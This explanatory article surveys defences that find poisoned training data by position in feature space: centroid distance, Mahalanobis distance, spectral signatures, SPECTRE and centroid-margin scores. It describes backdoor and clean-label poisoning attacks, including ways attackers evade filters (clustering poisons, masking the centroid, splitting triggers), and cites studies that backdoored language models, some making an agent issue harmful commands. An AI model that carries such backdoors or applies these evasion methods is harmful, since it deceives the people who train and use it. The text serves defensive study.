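# Finding poisoned training points by their position in feature space: distance from the class centre and nearness to other classes

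## What is a poisoned training point, and why look for it in feature space?

In data poisoning, an attacker adds or alters training examples to change what the trained machine-learning model does. Each such example is called a poisoned training point, or poison for short. Suppose a developer wants an image classifier to tell dogs from fish. The developer gathers a couple of thousand photographs from the web, pays people to label each one "dog" or "fish", and runs a training algorithm that adjusts the model until its answers match the labels. The developer has little control over the photographs, so anyone who leaves a picture where the collecting program will find it can slightly influence what the classifier learns.

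People also poison training data outside laboratories. *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey of the field (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), mentions a group of extremists who submitted pictures of portable ovens on wheels, tagged as "Jewish baby strollers", to corrupt Google's image search. The US standards institute NIST (2025) dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006. It targeted software that generates signatures for recognising computer worms.

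One family of defences tries to find poisoned examples before training starts. The defender turns every example into a vector and deletes the examples whose vectors lie far from their own class or suspiciously close to another.

### What attackers want, and which labels they use

An indiscriminate attack aims to raise the model's error on inputs in general. The crudest way is to upload dog photographs labelled as fish, which according to NIST may require poisoning a large percentage of the training data. Indiscriminate attacks are the easiest kind to notice because they lower accuracy on ordinary test images.

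In a targeted attack, the attacker picks one test example and tries to make the model misclassify it. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) did this to a dog-and-fish classifier much like the one above in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*. In each trial, they added one doctored photograph to 1,800 clean ones and trained the classifier. They ran 1,099 trials, each with a different target, and the classifier labelled the target as the wrong animal every time. Accuracy on other images fell by an average of 0.2%, from 99.5%, so a developer who looked only at overall accuracy would have had no reason to suspect an attack.

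The setting partly explains that perfect score. The researchers took a network that someone else had already trained and retrained only its last layer, which had more adjustable weights (2,048) than there were training images. When they trained every layer of a smaller network, they needed about 50 poisons per target and succeeded at most 60% of the time.

A backdoor attack changes the model's behaviour only when an input contains a pattern the attacker chose, called the trigger. NIST gives BadNets, from 2017, as the first example. The attackers pasted a small patch onto some training images and changed their labels to a target class. The classifier learned to associate the patch with the target class, and afterwards it assigned any image with the patch to that class.

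BadNets relies on wrong labels. A person checking the training set would find a fish with a patch on it labelled "dog", and might throw it out. The altered photographs that Shafahi and colleagues used would pass this check. To make a model classify a fish as a dog, they added a picture of a dog, labelled "dog", with changes too small to see. This is called a clean-label attack because every altered example still carries the label a human would give it. The attacker needs no influence over the labelling, which makes this the more realistic threat wherever somebody else assigns the labels. NIST gives the example of malware, where attackers can submit files to a shared database but antivirus programs label them.

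An attacker chooses the kind of label and the goal separately. Backdoor attacks can also use clean labels, though clean-label backdoors typically take more poisoned points than wrong-label ones.

### From pixels to features

A classifier receives a photograph as a long list of pixel values. Each layer of the network computes a new list of numbers from the one before it, and the last list before the final classification is called the feature vector. This vector has 2,048 entries in the network that Shafahi and colleagues used to classify dogs and fish. Feature space is the space of these vectors, and the encoder is the model that computes them.

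The final layer takes a weighted sum of the vector's entries for each class and picks the class with the largest sum. This divides feature space with flat surfaces, called decision boundaries. The network can only classify dogs and fish correctly if the earlier layers put them on opposite sides of a boundary, so training pushes those layers to separate them. A flat boundary doesn't require the dogs to be close together on their side, but in trained networks they usually are. Peri, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks*, report that features "tend to be well-clustered by class". A filter that measures distance from a class depends on this clustering.

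The comparison uses feature space because pixel distance is a poor measure of whether two images show the same kind of object. Shifting a photograph of a dog slightly to the left changes many pixels, though it still shows the same dog. Photographs of a brown dog and a brown fish in front of the same green curtain can be closer in pixel distance than two photographs of dogs in different gardens.

In the clean-label attack of Shafahi and colleagues, a poison looks almost identical to an ordinary dog image but lies close to the target fish in feature space. The attack worked just as well when they allowed no pixel to change by more than 2 on a scale of 255. They adjusted the image until its feature vector was less than 3 units from the target's, or until they reached the step limit. They took the 3-unit threshold from the smallest distance between any two training images. The poison's position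 in feature space therefore gives a defender a possible sign of tampering that pixel measurements would miss.

### The filter

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, write out the standard routine for simple classifiers whose inputs already serve as feature vectors. For images one more step comes in front, which makes four:

1. The defender runs every training example through an encoder and keeps the feature vectors. The encoder may be frozen, meaning that it never trained on the data under inspection, or it may be a first version of the classifier itself.
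2. The defender scores each example against its class. The usual reference point is the class centroid, the average feature vector of all examples with that label, and the simplest score is the distance from it.
3. The defender deletes every example whose score lies beyond a threshold. A common way to set the threshold is to fix a removal budget first, say the worst-scoring 5% of each class.
4. The defender trains the classifier again on what is left.

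The defender has no clean copy of the data, so the centroid in step 2 is an average over honest and poisoned examples together, and the poisoned examples influence the centroid they are measured against. Also, a budget of 5% removes 5% of the data even if nobody has attacked it. The honest examples removed are the filter's false positives.

Cleaning the data before training on it is called data sanitization, and the usual reference is Cretu, Stavrou and colleagues (2008). *Casting out demons* deals with sensors that learn what normal network traffic looks like and raise an alarm at anything else. If the training traffic contains an attack, the sensor learns that the attack is normal.

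Cretu and colleagues cut about 500 hours of recorded traffic into slices of 3 to 5 hours and trained a small model on each slice. All the models then voted on every packet, and the researchers removed the packets that too many models classified as abnormal. They reasoned that a typical attack is short and contaminates only a few slices, so the models trained on the other slices can outvote the contaminated ones. The average detection rate rose fivefold. The method uses no class labels or centroids, and it depends on attacks being rare and short. For attacks that persist through most of the recording, the researchers proposed that several sites share information.

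### Two assumptions

Position-based filters need a different pair of assumptions. The first is that a point must differ from the clean ones to do harm. Koh and colleagues give the defender's reasoning that a poison resembling the clean data will hardly move the model away from what it would learn from the clean data alone. The assumption seems fair as a rule of thumb, and NIST hedges it with the word "typically".

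However, NIST cites a result that a defender cannot distinguish a backdoor from a natural feature of the data without further assumptions about the attack. For example, a yellow sticker and a red collar might both appear only in pictures labelled "dog". The collar occurs naturally and the sticker was added by an attacker, but the training algorithm learns both in the same way, as features that predict the label.

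The second assumption is that the difference shows in the point's position, and it can fail even where the first one holds. Distance from the centroid leaves out direction, so an attacker may be able to find points that shift the decision boundary while their distance stays unremarkable. Koh and colleagues tested this with a defence-aware attacker, who knows which filter is in use and chooses the poisons accordingly. They added 3% of poisons to the training data of an email spam detector and a film-review sentiment classifier. Despite the filters, the error rose from 3% to 24% on the emails and from 12% to 29% on the reviews.

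The experiment used linear classifiers, which are far simpler than image networks, and the attacker could see both the clean training data and the test set. The figures are therefore closer to a worst case than to what a defender should usually expect. They do show that poisoned points don't always look odd on their own. In one technique, the attacker placed poisoned points close together, so that each had near neighbours and looked normal to a filter that searches for isolated points.

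### Measuring a filter

Recall is the share of the poisons that the filter deletes. Precision is the share of the deleted examples that are poisons. A filter can have much higher recall than precision. Peri and colleagues tested a centroid filter on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, against 16 clean-label attacks with 50 poisons each. The filter removed 395 of the 800 poisons, a recall of 49%, along with 1% of the clean images. If the clean set was the usual 50,000 training images, the filter deleted about 500 clean images and 25 poisons per attack, a precision of about 5%.

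Both numbers depend on where the defender puts the threshold. Two other measures summarize how well the scores work across all thresholds. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen poison gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen honest example, with ties counting half. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for a random one. AUPRC (the area under the precision-recall curve) is the average precision as the defender works down the list from the most suspicious example and recall rises. It therefore depends mostly on the top of the list, where the defender deletes examples.

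When there are few poisons, these two measures can differ greatly. Suppose a dataset contains 50 poisons and 50,000 clean images, and a detector ranks 500 clean images as the most suspicious, followed by all 50 poisons. The AUROC is 0.99, which looks excellent, but the AUPRC is about 0.05, and a defender who deletes the 500 top-ranked images removes no poisons.

The filter is ultimately judged by the model that step 4 produces. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test inputs that this model classifies correctly. It shows whether the filter removed too much data or, for an indiscriminate attack, whether the attack worked. Attack success is the share of attempts in which the model misclassifies the attacker's chosen target or assigns the triggered input to the attacker's class.

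A filter with high recall may still not reduce attack success, because recall is a percentage and the harm can depend on how many poisons remain. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents mixed into the training text. The documents carried a backdoor that made the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. A hundred documents were too few, but 250 were enough at every model size, although the largest models read more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. If the same count applied to what a filter leaves behind, an attacker with 25,000 documents could lose 99% of them and still succeed. However, gibberish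 is simple to teach. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether the backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant, and Anthropic, the AI company that took part in the study, says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour. Later work suggests that harder behaviours take more poisons. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) got only a weak effect from 2,500 documents when the model had to issue a harmful command. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) poisoned a later stage of training and again found that the outcome depended on the number of poisons, not their share of the data. None of their backdoors worked with fewer than 750 poisons.

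## How does a filter measure distance from a class centre?

The simplest measure of distance from the class centroid is the straight-line distance, also called the Euclidean distance. If f(x) is the feature vector of example x, y is its label, and c(y) is the centroid of that class, the score is

s(x, y) = ‖f(x) − c(y)‖.

The double bars stand for length. To compute it, the defender subtracts the centroid from the feature vector entry by entry, squares the differences, adds them up and takes the square root. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) calls a filter built on this score the sphere defence, because it keeps only examples inside a sphere around their class centroid. Some filters instead use cosine distance, which compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths.

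### Setting the threshold

The defender still has to choose the distance beyond which the filter removes a point. One option is a fixed radius for every class, such as 10 units, but this only works if the defender knows the scale of the features beforehand. Another encoder might produce vectors ten times as long, and a filter with the same radius would then delete almost every point.

A quantile adjusts to the scale of the distances. Steinhardt and colleagues give each class its own radius, chosen for example so that the filter removes 30% of the data. A defender can also delete the farthest 5% of examples across all classes combined, which gives a different result when some classes are more spread out than others. Suppose two equally large classes follow normal distributions along a single feature, with standard deviations of 1 and 2. The combined 5% threshold is about 3.3 for both, which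 removes roughly 10% of the wide class and 0.1% of the narrow one. A poisoned point 3 units from the centre of the narrow class survives, although only 0.3% of honest examples in that class lie so far out. If each class has its own 5% quantile, the narrow class gets a threshold of about 2 and the filter deletes the poisoned point.

A filter that sets its cutoff at a 5% quantile per class never deletes more than 5% of the class that holds the poisons. If an attacker adds 500 poisons to a class of 5,000 honest images, the filter deletes 275 images from that class. At least 225 poisons remain, even if every poison scores as more suspicious than every honest image.

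*Embeddings based Anomaly Detection for Cleaning Global Crop Type Reference Datasets* (Shah, Van Tricht and colleagues, 2026) uses a rule that deletes little from a clean class. The rule is meant to find honest labelling mistakes in satellite data on crops, not attacks. It groups examples by crop and area, then computes each group's median score and median absolute deviation (the median distance of the scores from that median). It flags examples whose scores exceed the median by more than four of these deviations, and never flags more than 10% of a group. That cap suits occasional mistakes, but it would leave most of the poisons in a heavily poisoned class.

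### Calibrating on trusted examples

The quantile and median rules all set the threshold from data that may contain poisoned points. *Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection* (Paudice, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2018) instead assumes that the defender can check a small set of examples by hand. The defender splits this trusted set by class, fits one outlier detector per class, and scores the trusted examples. Each class's threshold is the 90th, 95th or 99th percentile of its scores. The defender then deletes every new, unchecked example whose score exceeds the threshold for its label.

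With the threshold at the 99th percentile, the filter should delete about 1% of honest examples, provided that the new honest data resemble the trusted data. It can delete any number of poisons, including all 500 in the example above, if they score above the threshold.

Three of Paudice and colleagues' five scores measure how far an example lies from its neighbours in the trusted set. They did not test distance from the centroid, but the calibration works the same way for any score. They attacked linear classifiers with poisons chosen to raise the error as much as possible. For a spam classifier with 200 training emails, adding 20% of poisons raised the error from 11.2% to 19.5%. With distance to the fifth-nearest neighbour as the score and a threshold at the 99th percentile, the error was 11.4% at every poisoning rate they tried. For a classifier that tells handwritten ones from sevens,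 the poisons raised the error from 3.7% to 39.1%, and the filter reduced it to about 7%.

These attackers made no effort to avoid detection, and their poisons were far from the honest data. When the researchers flipped the labels of randomly chosen emails, the attack did slightly less damage but the filter helped much less, lowering the error from 18.0% to 14.9%. The trusted set was also as large as the training set (200 examples for emails and 800 for digits), so the defender could have skipped the filter and trained on the trusted examples. The method is more useful when the trusted set is much smaller than the training set, but the experiments did not cover that case.

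### How poisons move the centre

Without trusted data, a filter computes the class centroid from the poisons as well as the honest points. Suppose 100 honest points lie at 0 along some feature and 30 poisons lie at 1.8. The true centre of the class is 0, but the average of all 130 points is 30 × 1.8 / 130 = 0.415. Measured from this average, the poisons are only 1.385 away, and the honest points are 0.415 away instead of 0. A filter that removes points more than 1.5 from the computed centre would therefore keep every poison, although the same radius around the true centre would have excluded them all.

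In general, the centroid moves by the poisons' share of the class multiplied by their average distance from the honest centre. A few poisons at a moderate distance barely move it, but a large group can pull it close enough to make themselves harder to detect, which statisticians call masking. Steinhardt and colleagues found that an attacker who plans for this effect can place points well outside the region that a filter would accept if it knew the true centres, which affects how much damage the attacker can do.

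An experiment on traffic signs fits this account. He, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Q-Detection*, changed some of the labels in a set of 39,209 images, then kept only the 4,000 images closest to the mean of their class. With 3% of the labels changed, the selection contained 15% as many poisons as a random selection of the same size. With 30% changed, it contained 88% as many, so selecting by distance was little better than selecting at random. The centroids may have moved towards the poisons, but the network that supplied the features could also have learned from the wrong labels, and the researchers did not isolate the cause.

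A defender can use a centre that reacts less to extreme points. The median of the 130 points above is 0, where the honest points are. For feature vectors, the defender can take the median of each entry separately, or use a trimmed centroid like the one Shah and colleagues use. They start with the ordinary mean, set aside a fixed share of the examples farthest from it, and compute the mean of the rest. They then measure all distances again from the new mean and repeat the trimming until the mean stops moving.

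The defender has to trim a large enough share of the points. Poisons make up 23% of the 130 points. If the defender trims 25%, the first round removes all the poisons and the centre moves to 0. If the defender trims only 10%, or 13 points, 17 poisons stay in the average and the centre settles at 0.26, no matter how many times the defender repeats the procedure.

Trimming can't help when the poisons outnumber the clean points, because it then removes the clean ones. Shah and colleagues saw a similar failure when they planted errors in their own data. Their score averages centroid distance and neighbour distance. For labels changed at random, it reached an AUROC between 0.66 and 0.84, depending on the region. When they relabelled everything from one source, the AUROC fell to 0.50, because the corrupted examples formed a consistent group with its own centre and none of them stood out.

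### Allowing for the shape of a class

Even with the right centre, Euclidean distance weights all directions equally, but clean examples often vary a lot in some directions and very little in others. For instance, a dog classifier's features might change a lot with the lighting and hardly at all with the shape of the ears.

Suppose the data has two features. Class A has its centre at (0, 0), with a standard deviation of 0.5 horizontally and 2 vertically, and class B has its centre at (4, 0). Two points carry the label A: p at (1.8, 0) and q at (0, 3). Point p, which lies towards class B, is more unusual for class A, but Euclidean distance makes q look more suspicious because q is 3 from the centre of A and p is only 1.8. If A follows a normal distribution, about 13% of its clean points lie at least as far out vertically as q, while only about 3 in 10,000 lie at least as far out horizontally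 as p.

The Mahalanobis distance corrects for this by measuring each deviation relative to the class's spread in that direction. When the features vary independently, as here, the defender divides the deviation in each feature by that feature's standard deviation before computing the Euclidean distance. That gives 3 / 2 = 1.5 for q and 1.8 / 0.5 = 3.6 for p, so the ranking reverses. A Euclidean radius of 2.5 deletes q and keeps p, while a Mahalanobis threshold of 2.5 deletes p and keeps q.

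Features usually vary together, and the general formula takes that into account. If z is the feature vector, c the centroid and S the covariance matrix, which records the variance of each feature and how each pair of features varies together, the distance is

√((z − c)ᵀ S⁻¹ (z − c)).

S is hard to estimate when there are many features. With two features, it has three distinct entries to estimate, but with 2,048, as in the dog-and-fish network, it has about 2.1 million. If a class has fewer examples than features, the estimate of S has no inverse and the formula can't be used. Defenders avoid this by keeping only the variances, which ignores how features vary together, or by reducing the number of features first.

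Poisons also distort the covariance. Suppose class A has 100 clean points and an attacker adds 30 poisons, all at p. The horizontal average moves to 0.415, as before, and the horizontal standard deviation grows from 0.5 to about 0.88. The Mahalanobis distance of p falls from 3.6 to 1.6, while that of q is now 1.8, so q again looks more suspicious than p. A Mahalanobis filter therefore needs robust estimates of both the centre and the covariance.

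### Classes with several clusters

Both distances rely on a class forming a single cluster around its centre. A class called "dog" might instead contain close-ups of puppies and distant shots of hunting dogs, with little in between. If these two clusters lie at −3 and +3 along some feature, the class centre is at 0, where there are no dogs. A clean photograph then has a distance of about 3, while a poisoned one at 0 has a distance of 0 and looks the least suspicious.

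A mixture model describes such a class as several clusters, each with its own centre and spread. The defender can then measure how well an example fits its nearest cluster. But if 30 poisons lie close together, the model may give them their own cluster, and each poison will then be near a centre.

Li, Miller and colleagues, in *BIC-based Mixture Model Defense against Data Poisoning Attacks on Classifiers*, deal with this by checking whether another class explains a cluster's examples better. They use the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a score that falls as the model fits the data better and rises with every parameter it needs. They first fit a mixture model to each class, choosing the number of clusters that gives the lowest BIC. For each cluster, they then calculate how the total BIC would change if they moved examples to whichever class makes them most probable and either refitted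 or removed the cluster. They make the change that lowers the total BIC most and repeat until no change lowers it. Finally, they delete all examples that have ended up in a class that doesn't match their label.

The test used about 17,500 emails in two classes, spam and ordinary mail. The clean data needed 39 clusters across the two classes. The attacker added between 1,000 and 6,000 mislabelled emails. The filter found 81% to 90% of them and deleted between 2.5% and 11% of the correctly labelled emails. With 6,000 mislabelled emails in one class, the accuracy of a linear classifier rose from 75% to 93% after filtering, compared with 95% on clean data.

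These poisons suit the method well because a spam email labelled as ordinary mail fits the spam class better. The researchers assumed an attacker who doesn't know about the filter. A clean-label poison may fit its own class well enough to stay in it.

### Why a large shift can disappear

For images, Li and colleagues fitted their clusters to feature vectors with 512 entries. In a space with that many dimensions, distance from a centre has another weakness, unrelated to the shape of the class.

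Suppose the clean examples of a class follow a standard normal distribution, so that each of the 512 features has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The squared distance from the centre is the sum of the 512 squared features, each of which averages 1, so it averages 512 and the distance itself averages about 22.6. The standard deviation of this distance is only about 0.7, so nearly all clean examples lie between 20.5 and 24.7 from the centre, and practically none lie close to it.

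Suppose an attacker shifts some examples by 5 units in one direction. Along that direction, the poisons lie five standard deviations out, where there are almost no clean examples. But the shift adds only 25 to a squared distance of 512. The average distance rises to about 23.2, and the increase of 0.55 is smaller than the ordinary spread of clean distances. A filter that deletes the farthest 5% of clean examples would catch about a fifth of these poisons. The AUROC for separating poisons from clean examples by distance is about 0.7.

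Mahalanobis distance gives the same result here, since every feature already has a standard deviation of 1. Both distances add up the deviations in all 512 directions, and 511 of them contain only noise. With 20 features instead of 512, the same shift would raise the average distance from about 4.4 to 6.7, which is roughly three standard deviations of the distance. So the defender would like to ignore most directions, but first has to find out which ones matter.

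### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, proposed a way to find the direction from the poisoned data alone. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Train a network on all the data, including any poisons.
2. For each label, collect the feature vectors and subtract their mean.
3. Find the direction v along which these vectors vary most. A standard matrix calculation, the singular value decomposition, gives it.
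4. Score each example by its squared deviation along v, which is ((f(x) − c(y)) · v)², and delete the examples with the highest scores. The number to delete is 1.5 times the largest number of poisons that the defender expects.
5. Train a new network from scratch on the rest.

The poisons themselves make the direction visible. If they make up a share ε of the class, and Δ is the difference between the honest mean and the poisoned mean, the covariance of the whole class is

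(1 − ε) × honest covariance + ε × poison covariance + ε(1 − ε) ΔΔᵀ.

The last term adds variance only along Δ. In the 512-dimensional example with 5% poisons, it adds 0.05 × 0.95 × 25, or about 1.2. The variance is then 2.2 along the shift and 1 in every other direction, so v should point roughly along the shift. The poisons stand out clearly once the defender measures only along v.

Tran and colleagues also proved that some threshold along v removes less than a fraction ε of the honest examples and misses less than a fraction ε of the poisons, if neither group has a variance above σ² in any direction and the squared length of Δ is at least 6σ²/ε. With σ = 1 and 5% of the examples poisoned, the means have to be about 11 apart, so the guarantee doesn't cover the shift of 5, even though the method should work there. With 1% poisoned, the means have to be more than 24 apart. The researchers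 didn't try to find the best constants, but the condition does get harder to meet as the attacker uses fewer poisons.

Their experiments used CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images in each of ten classes. They planted backdoors like those of BadNets, using 250 or 500 poisons and a small mark, sometimes a single pixel, as the trigger. In one case, they added 250 marked planes labelled "bird", and the network classified 74% of marked test planes as birds. The filter missed 57 of the 250 poisons, its worst result in the main experiments, but after retraining, the network classified only 2.0% of marked test planes as birds, close to the 1.2% for a network trained on clean data. In most other cases the filter missed ten poisons or fewer. It also worked when the researchers merged cats and dogs into a single class, "pets", to make the clean images more varied.

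Plain distance did worse because the lengths of the clean and poisoned feature vectors overlapped substantially. In the planes-and-birds example, the poisons moved the class's average vector, which had a length of about 79, by only 6.2. But the largest singular value, which measures the spread along v, rose from 1,194 to 1,613. The method also failed on raw pixels. The researchers attribute this to training amplifying the mark, because the network can use it to predict the label.

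All these poisons had wrong labels. A network is less likely to separate correctly labelled poisons from the unpoisoned examples. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) describes a clean-label attack in which the poisoned images don't show the trigger either. The researchers told the filter which class contained the 100 poisons and let it flag 135 images. For most pairs of classes it found no poisons, and in the best case it found almost half.

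### SPECTRE

Spectral signatures can also fail on wrongly labelled poisons if the honest examples vary more in some other direction. In the class A example, even with 30 poisons at p, the variance is about 3.1 vertically and only 0.8 horizontally, so the direction v is vertical. Along v, q deviates by 3 and p by 0, so the filter would delete q before any of the poisons.

In *SPECTRE*, Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021) found that this also happens with real features. They placed a single-pixel trigger on CIFAR-10 images. With 512 or more poisoned images, the spectral signatures filter removed the backdoor completely. With about 64 to 256, it failed, although 125 were enough for the attack to work 63% of the time. In this range, the filter mostly deleted clean images, and the backdoor sometimes worked better than with no filter. Tran and colleagues had reported better results, usually succeeding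 against 250 poisoned images.

The attacker can also spread the poisons over several directions. Hayase and colleagues tested an attack in which half of the poisons have one marked pixel and half have another, while the test image has both. With 500 poisons, the spectral signatures filter missed most of them, and the attack still worked 91% of the time.

SPECTRE evens out the variation among honest examples, then looks for the direction that reveals the poisons. After identifying the class the attacker targeted, it reduces the feature vectors to the k directions in which they vary most. It estimates the mean and covariance of the honest examples with a robust method, which limits the influence of a small share of poisons. It then whitens the data with these estimates, rescaling it so that honest examples have the same spread in all directions. In the class A example, with the correct honest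 estimates, whitening moves p to (3.6, 0) and q to (0, 1.5). The class now varies most along the horizontal axis, where the poisons stand out.

The reduction to k directions is necessary because the number of examples the robust method needs grows with the square of the number of features. Hayase and colleagues had 4,096 features but only 5,000 honest images per class. Choosing too small a k may lose the direction that separates the poisons, while choosing too large a k makes the covariance estimate unreliable. In one of their tests, SPECTRE failed completely at k = 60. They therefore wrote a separate procedure to choose k.

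After whitening in k dimensions with robust estimates of the class mean and covariance, a vector's squared length is its squared Mahalanobis distance from the class centre. A filter could use that as its score, or it could look only along the direction of greatest variance, as spectral signatures do. SPECTRE uses a compromise called the quantum entropy score, which counts every direction but gives more weight to those in which the whitened data vary most. A parameter α controls how strongly the score favours those directions. At α = 0 the score is the squared Mahalanobis distance divided by k, and as α grows it approaches the squared deviation along the top direction. SPECTRE uses α = 4 throughout. The table shows how many poisons remained after filtering with each kind of score in three attacks. The filter always deleted 1.5 times as many images as there were poisons.

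| Pixels used as triggers | Poisons added | Left by Mahalanobis distance (α = 0) | Left by SPECTRE's score (α = 4) | Left by top direction only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 500 | 3 | 0 | 118 |
| Two | 250 | 69 | 30 | 97 |
| Three | 62 | 22 | 5 | 5 |

Distance from the centre does surprisingly well in this comparison. Against the single-pixel trigger it missed 3 of 500 poisons, while the top direction missed 118. In the earlier examples, distance struggled mostly because of noise in irrelevant directions and estimates distorted by the poisons, and SPECTRE reduces both before it computes any score. But distance still missed more than a quarter of the poisons in the two-pixel attack and more than a third in the three-pixel attack, so the extra weight on the directions that reveal poisons was useful.

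With the full method, the single-pixel backdoor disappeared at every number of poisons tested. The defender has to estimate the share of poisons, and even if that figure is right, at least a third of the deleted images are honest. The robust estimate has a mathematical guarantee only when the honest data follow a normal distribution, and real features may not. *Towards a Defense against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning* later proved that a defence using SPECTRE as its filter prevents backdoors in a simplified version of a setting where many participants train a shared model on their own data.

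Results on other attacks have been mixed. *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023) tested SPECTRE on backdoors in distilled datasets, which compress a large training set into a few synthetic images. SPECTRE separated the poisoned samples well on SVHN, a set of house-number images, but not on CIFAR-10, and its accuracy on STL10 never exceeded 50%. Spectral signatures are still in use. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies them to models trained on program code, where poisoning 1% of the data was enough to create a backdoor that worked every time.

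## How does a filter tell that a point lies too near another class?

The distance from a class centre does not measure how near a point is to other classes. In the two-feature example, class A has its centre at (0, 0), class B has its centre at (4, 0), and the point p at (1.8, 0) is labelled A. A point at (−1.8, 0) is just as far from the centre of A in both Euclidean and Mahalanobis distance. But p would be closer to B's centre than to A's if it moved more than 0.2 units to the right, while the other point would have to move more than 3.8.

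If an attacker puts enough points labelled A among the examples of B, the decision boundary moves into B to fit them, and some clean B examples are misclassified. The doctored dog photographs in the dog-and-fish attack worked in a similar way. A filter can look for such points by comparing each example with the other classes as well as its own.

### The slab score

Besides the sphere defence, Steinhardt and colleagues describe a slab defence, which measures position only along the line between two class centroids. If c(y) is the centroid of the example's own class and c(y′) is that of the other class, the score is

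s(x, y) = |(f(x) − c(y)) · (c(y) − c(y′))|.

The dot means the defender multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds the results. For p, the vectors are (1.8, 0) and (−4, 0), which gives −7.2, and the vertical bars remove the sign, so the score is 7.2. The point q at (0, 3) scores 0 because it lies directly above the centre of A and is no nearer to B along the line between the two centres. This reverses the Euclidean ranking. Dividing 7.2 by 4, the distance between the centres, gives 1.8, the distance of p from its own centre along that line.

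Koh and colleagues explain that the slab defence treats the line between the class centroids as the only relevant direction. That helps when there are many features, as in the 512-dimensional example, where noise in the other directions hid a shift of 5 units. If the shift points straight at the other class, it measures five standard deviations in the slab score. If it points in a random direction, only about 0.2 of the 5 units typically lies along the line, and the slab score misses it almost completely. Spectral signatures would be more likely to catch that shift, because they take the direction from the variation in the data and not from the centroids.

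Because the formula drops the sign, the point at (−1.8, 0) also scores 7.2, even though it lies on the side of A that faces away from B. The filter therefore uses some of its limited deletions on examples that are easy to classify. Deleting them does little to help a support vector machine, the kind of linear classifier that Steinhardt and colleagues studied, because an example far enough on the correct side of the boundary adds nothing to the training loss. A defender who only wants to catch points near B can keep the sign and delete only on the side facing B.

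Poisons can also distort the slab score. The 30 poisons at p that pulled the centre of A towards them lower p's score from 7.2 to about 5.0 and raise q's from 0 to about 1.5. So p still ranks first, whereas the same poisons reversed the ranking by Mahalanobis distance. An attacker could do more damage by placing poisons above or below the line between the centroids to tilt that line.

### The centroid margin

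The slab formula covers two classes. With ten classes, each one has nine lines to other centroids, and the defender would have to decide which to use. The centroid margin avoids this by comparing an example's distance from its own centroid with its distance from the nearest other centroid:

m(x, y) = ‖f(x) − c(y)‖ − (distance from f(x) to the nearest other centroid).

A higher margin is more suspicious, and a positive margin means the example is closer to another class's centroid than to its own class's. The margin is 1.8 − 2.2 = −0.4 for p and 3 − 5 = −2 for q, so p is again more suspicious. A filter that deletes only examples with a positive margin would keep both.

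The margin is closely related to the slab score, which is easiest to see with squared distances. If z is the feature vector, a its own centroid and b the other one, then

‖z − a‖² − ‖z − b‖² = 2(z − a) · (b − a) − ‖b − a‖².

The product on the right is the slab score with its sign kept, so it is positive towards B. The squared margin is 2 × 7.2 − 16 = −1.6 for p and −16 for q. Dividing these by 8, twice the distance between the centroids, gives −0.2 and −2. Without their signs, these are the distances of p and q from the midline, the vertical line halfway between the centroids. With two classes, the squared margin therefore ranks the examples of A exactly as the signed slab score does.

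Some filters use cosine similarity instead. Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, scale all feature vectors and centroids to length 1. They take an example's highest similarity to any centroid and subtract its similarity to its own. For vectors of length 1, the similarity is simply the product f · c, and the squared distance is

‖f − c‖² = 1 + 1 − 2(f · c).

Rearranging this gives f · c = 1 − ½‖f − c‖². If c(j) is the most similar centroid, the cosine margin is therefore

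f · c(j) − f · c(y) = ½(‖f − c(y)‖² − ‖f − c(j)‖²),

or half the difference of the squared distances. For example, if a feature vector is 50 degrees from its own centroid and 40 degrees from another, the similarities are 0.643 and 0.766, and the margin is 0.123. The squared distances are 0.714 and 0.468, and half their difference is also 0.123.

Dey and Islam include the example's own class when they look for the highest similarity, so the score can't fall below zero. In their tests on CIFAR-10, about 92% of the images scored exactly zero because their own centroid was the most similar. This doesn't affect a filter that deletes at most 5% of the images, but one that had to delete 10% would run out of positive scores and have to choose about 2% of the images arbitrarily. The defender could avoid this by leaving the example's own class out of the comparison.

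A centroid margin can also be misleading when a class consists of several clusters. In the earlier example of dogs in two clusters at −3 and +3, suppose the fish centroid is at 5. An unpoisoned dog at +3 is 3 units from the dog centroid but only 2 from the fish centroid. Its margin is +1, and the filter might delete the whole cluster.

### Distance to a trained boundary

The midline is a good boundary only if the classes have similar shapes. If both classes stretch along the same diagonal, the best boundary follows that diagonal and cuts the line between the centroids at an angle. A classifier can learn such a boundary, and the defender can then measure how far each example lies from it.

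The sum that a network's final layer computes for each class is called a logit. If z is the feature vector, the logit of class i is wᵢ · z + bᵢ, where the weights wᵢ and the constant bᵢ come from training. The boundary between classes i and j lies where their logits are equal. Its distance from z, as given by Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, is

(logit of i − logit of j) / ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖.

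Suppose B has the same size and spread as A, so that the midline is the best boundary. A last layer with this boundary could give A the logit 6 − 3h, where h is the horizontal position, and B the logit 0. For p, the logit of A is 0.6, and dividing it by 3, the length of the weight difference, gives a distance of 0.2 to the boundary. For q, the same calculation gives 6 / 3 = 2. Doubling the weights would double the logits but leave the distances unchanged.

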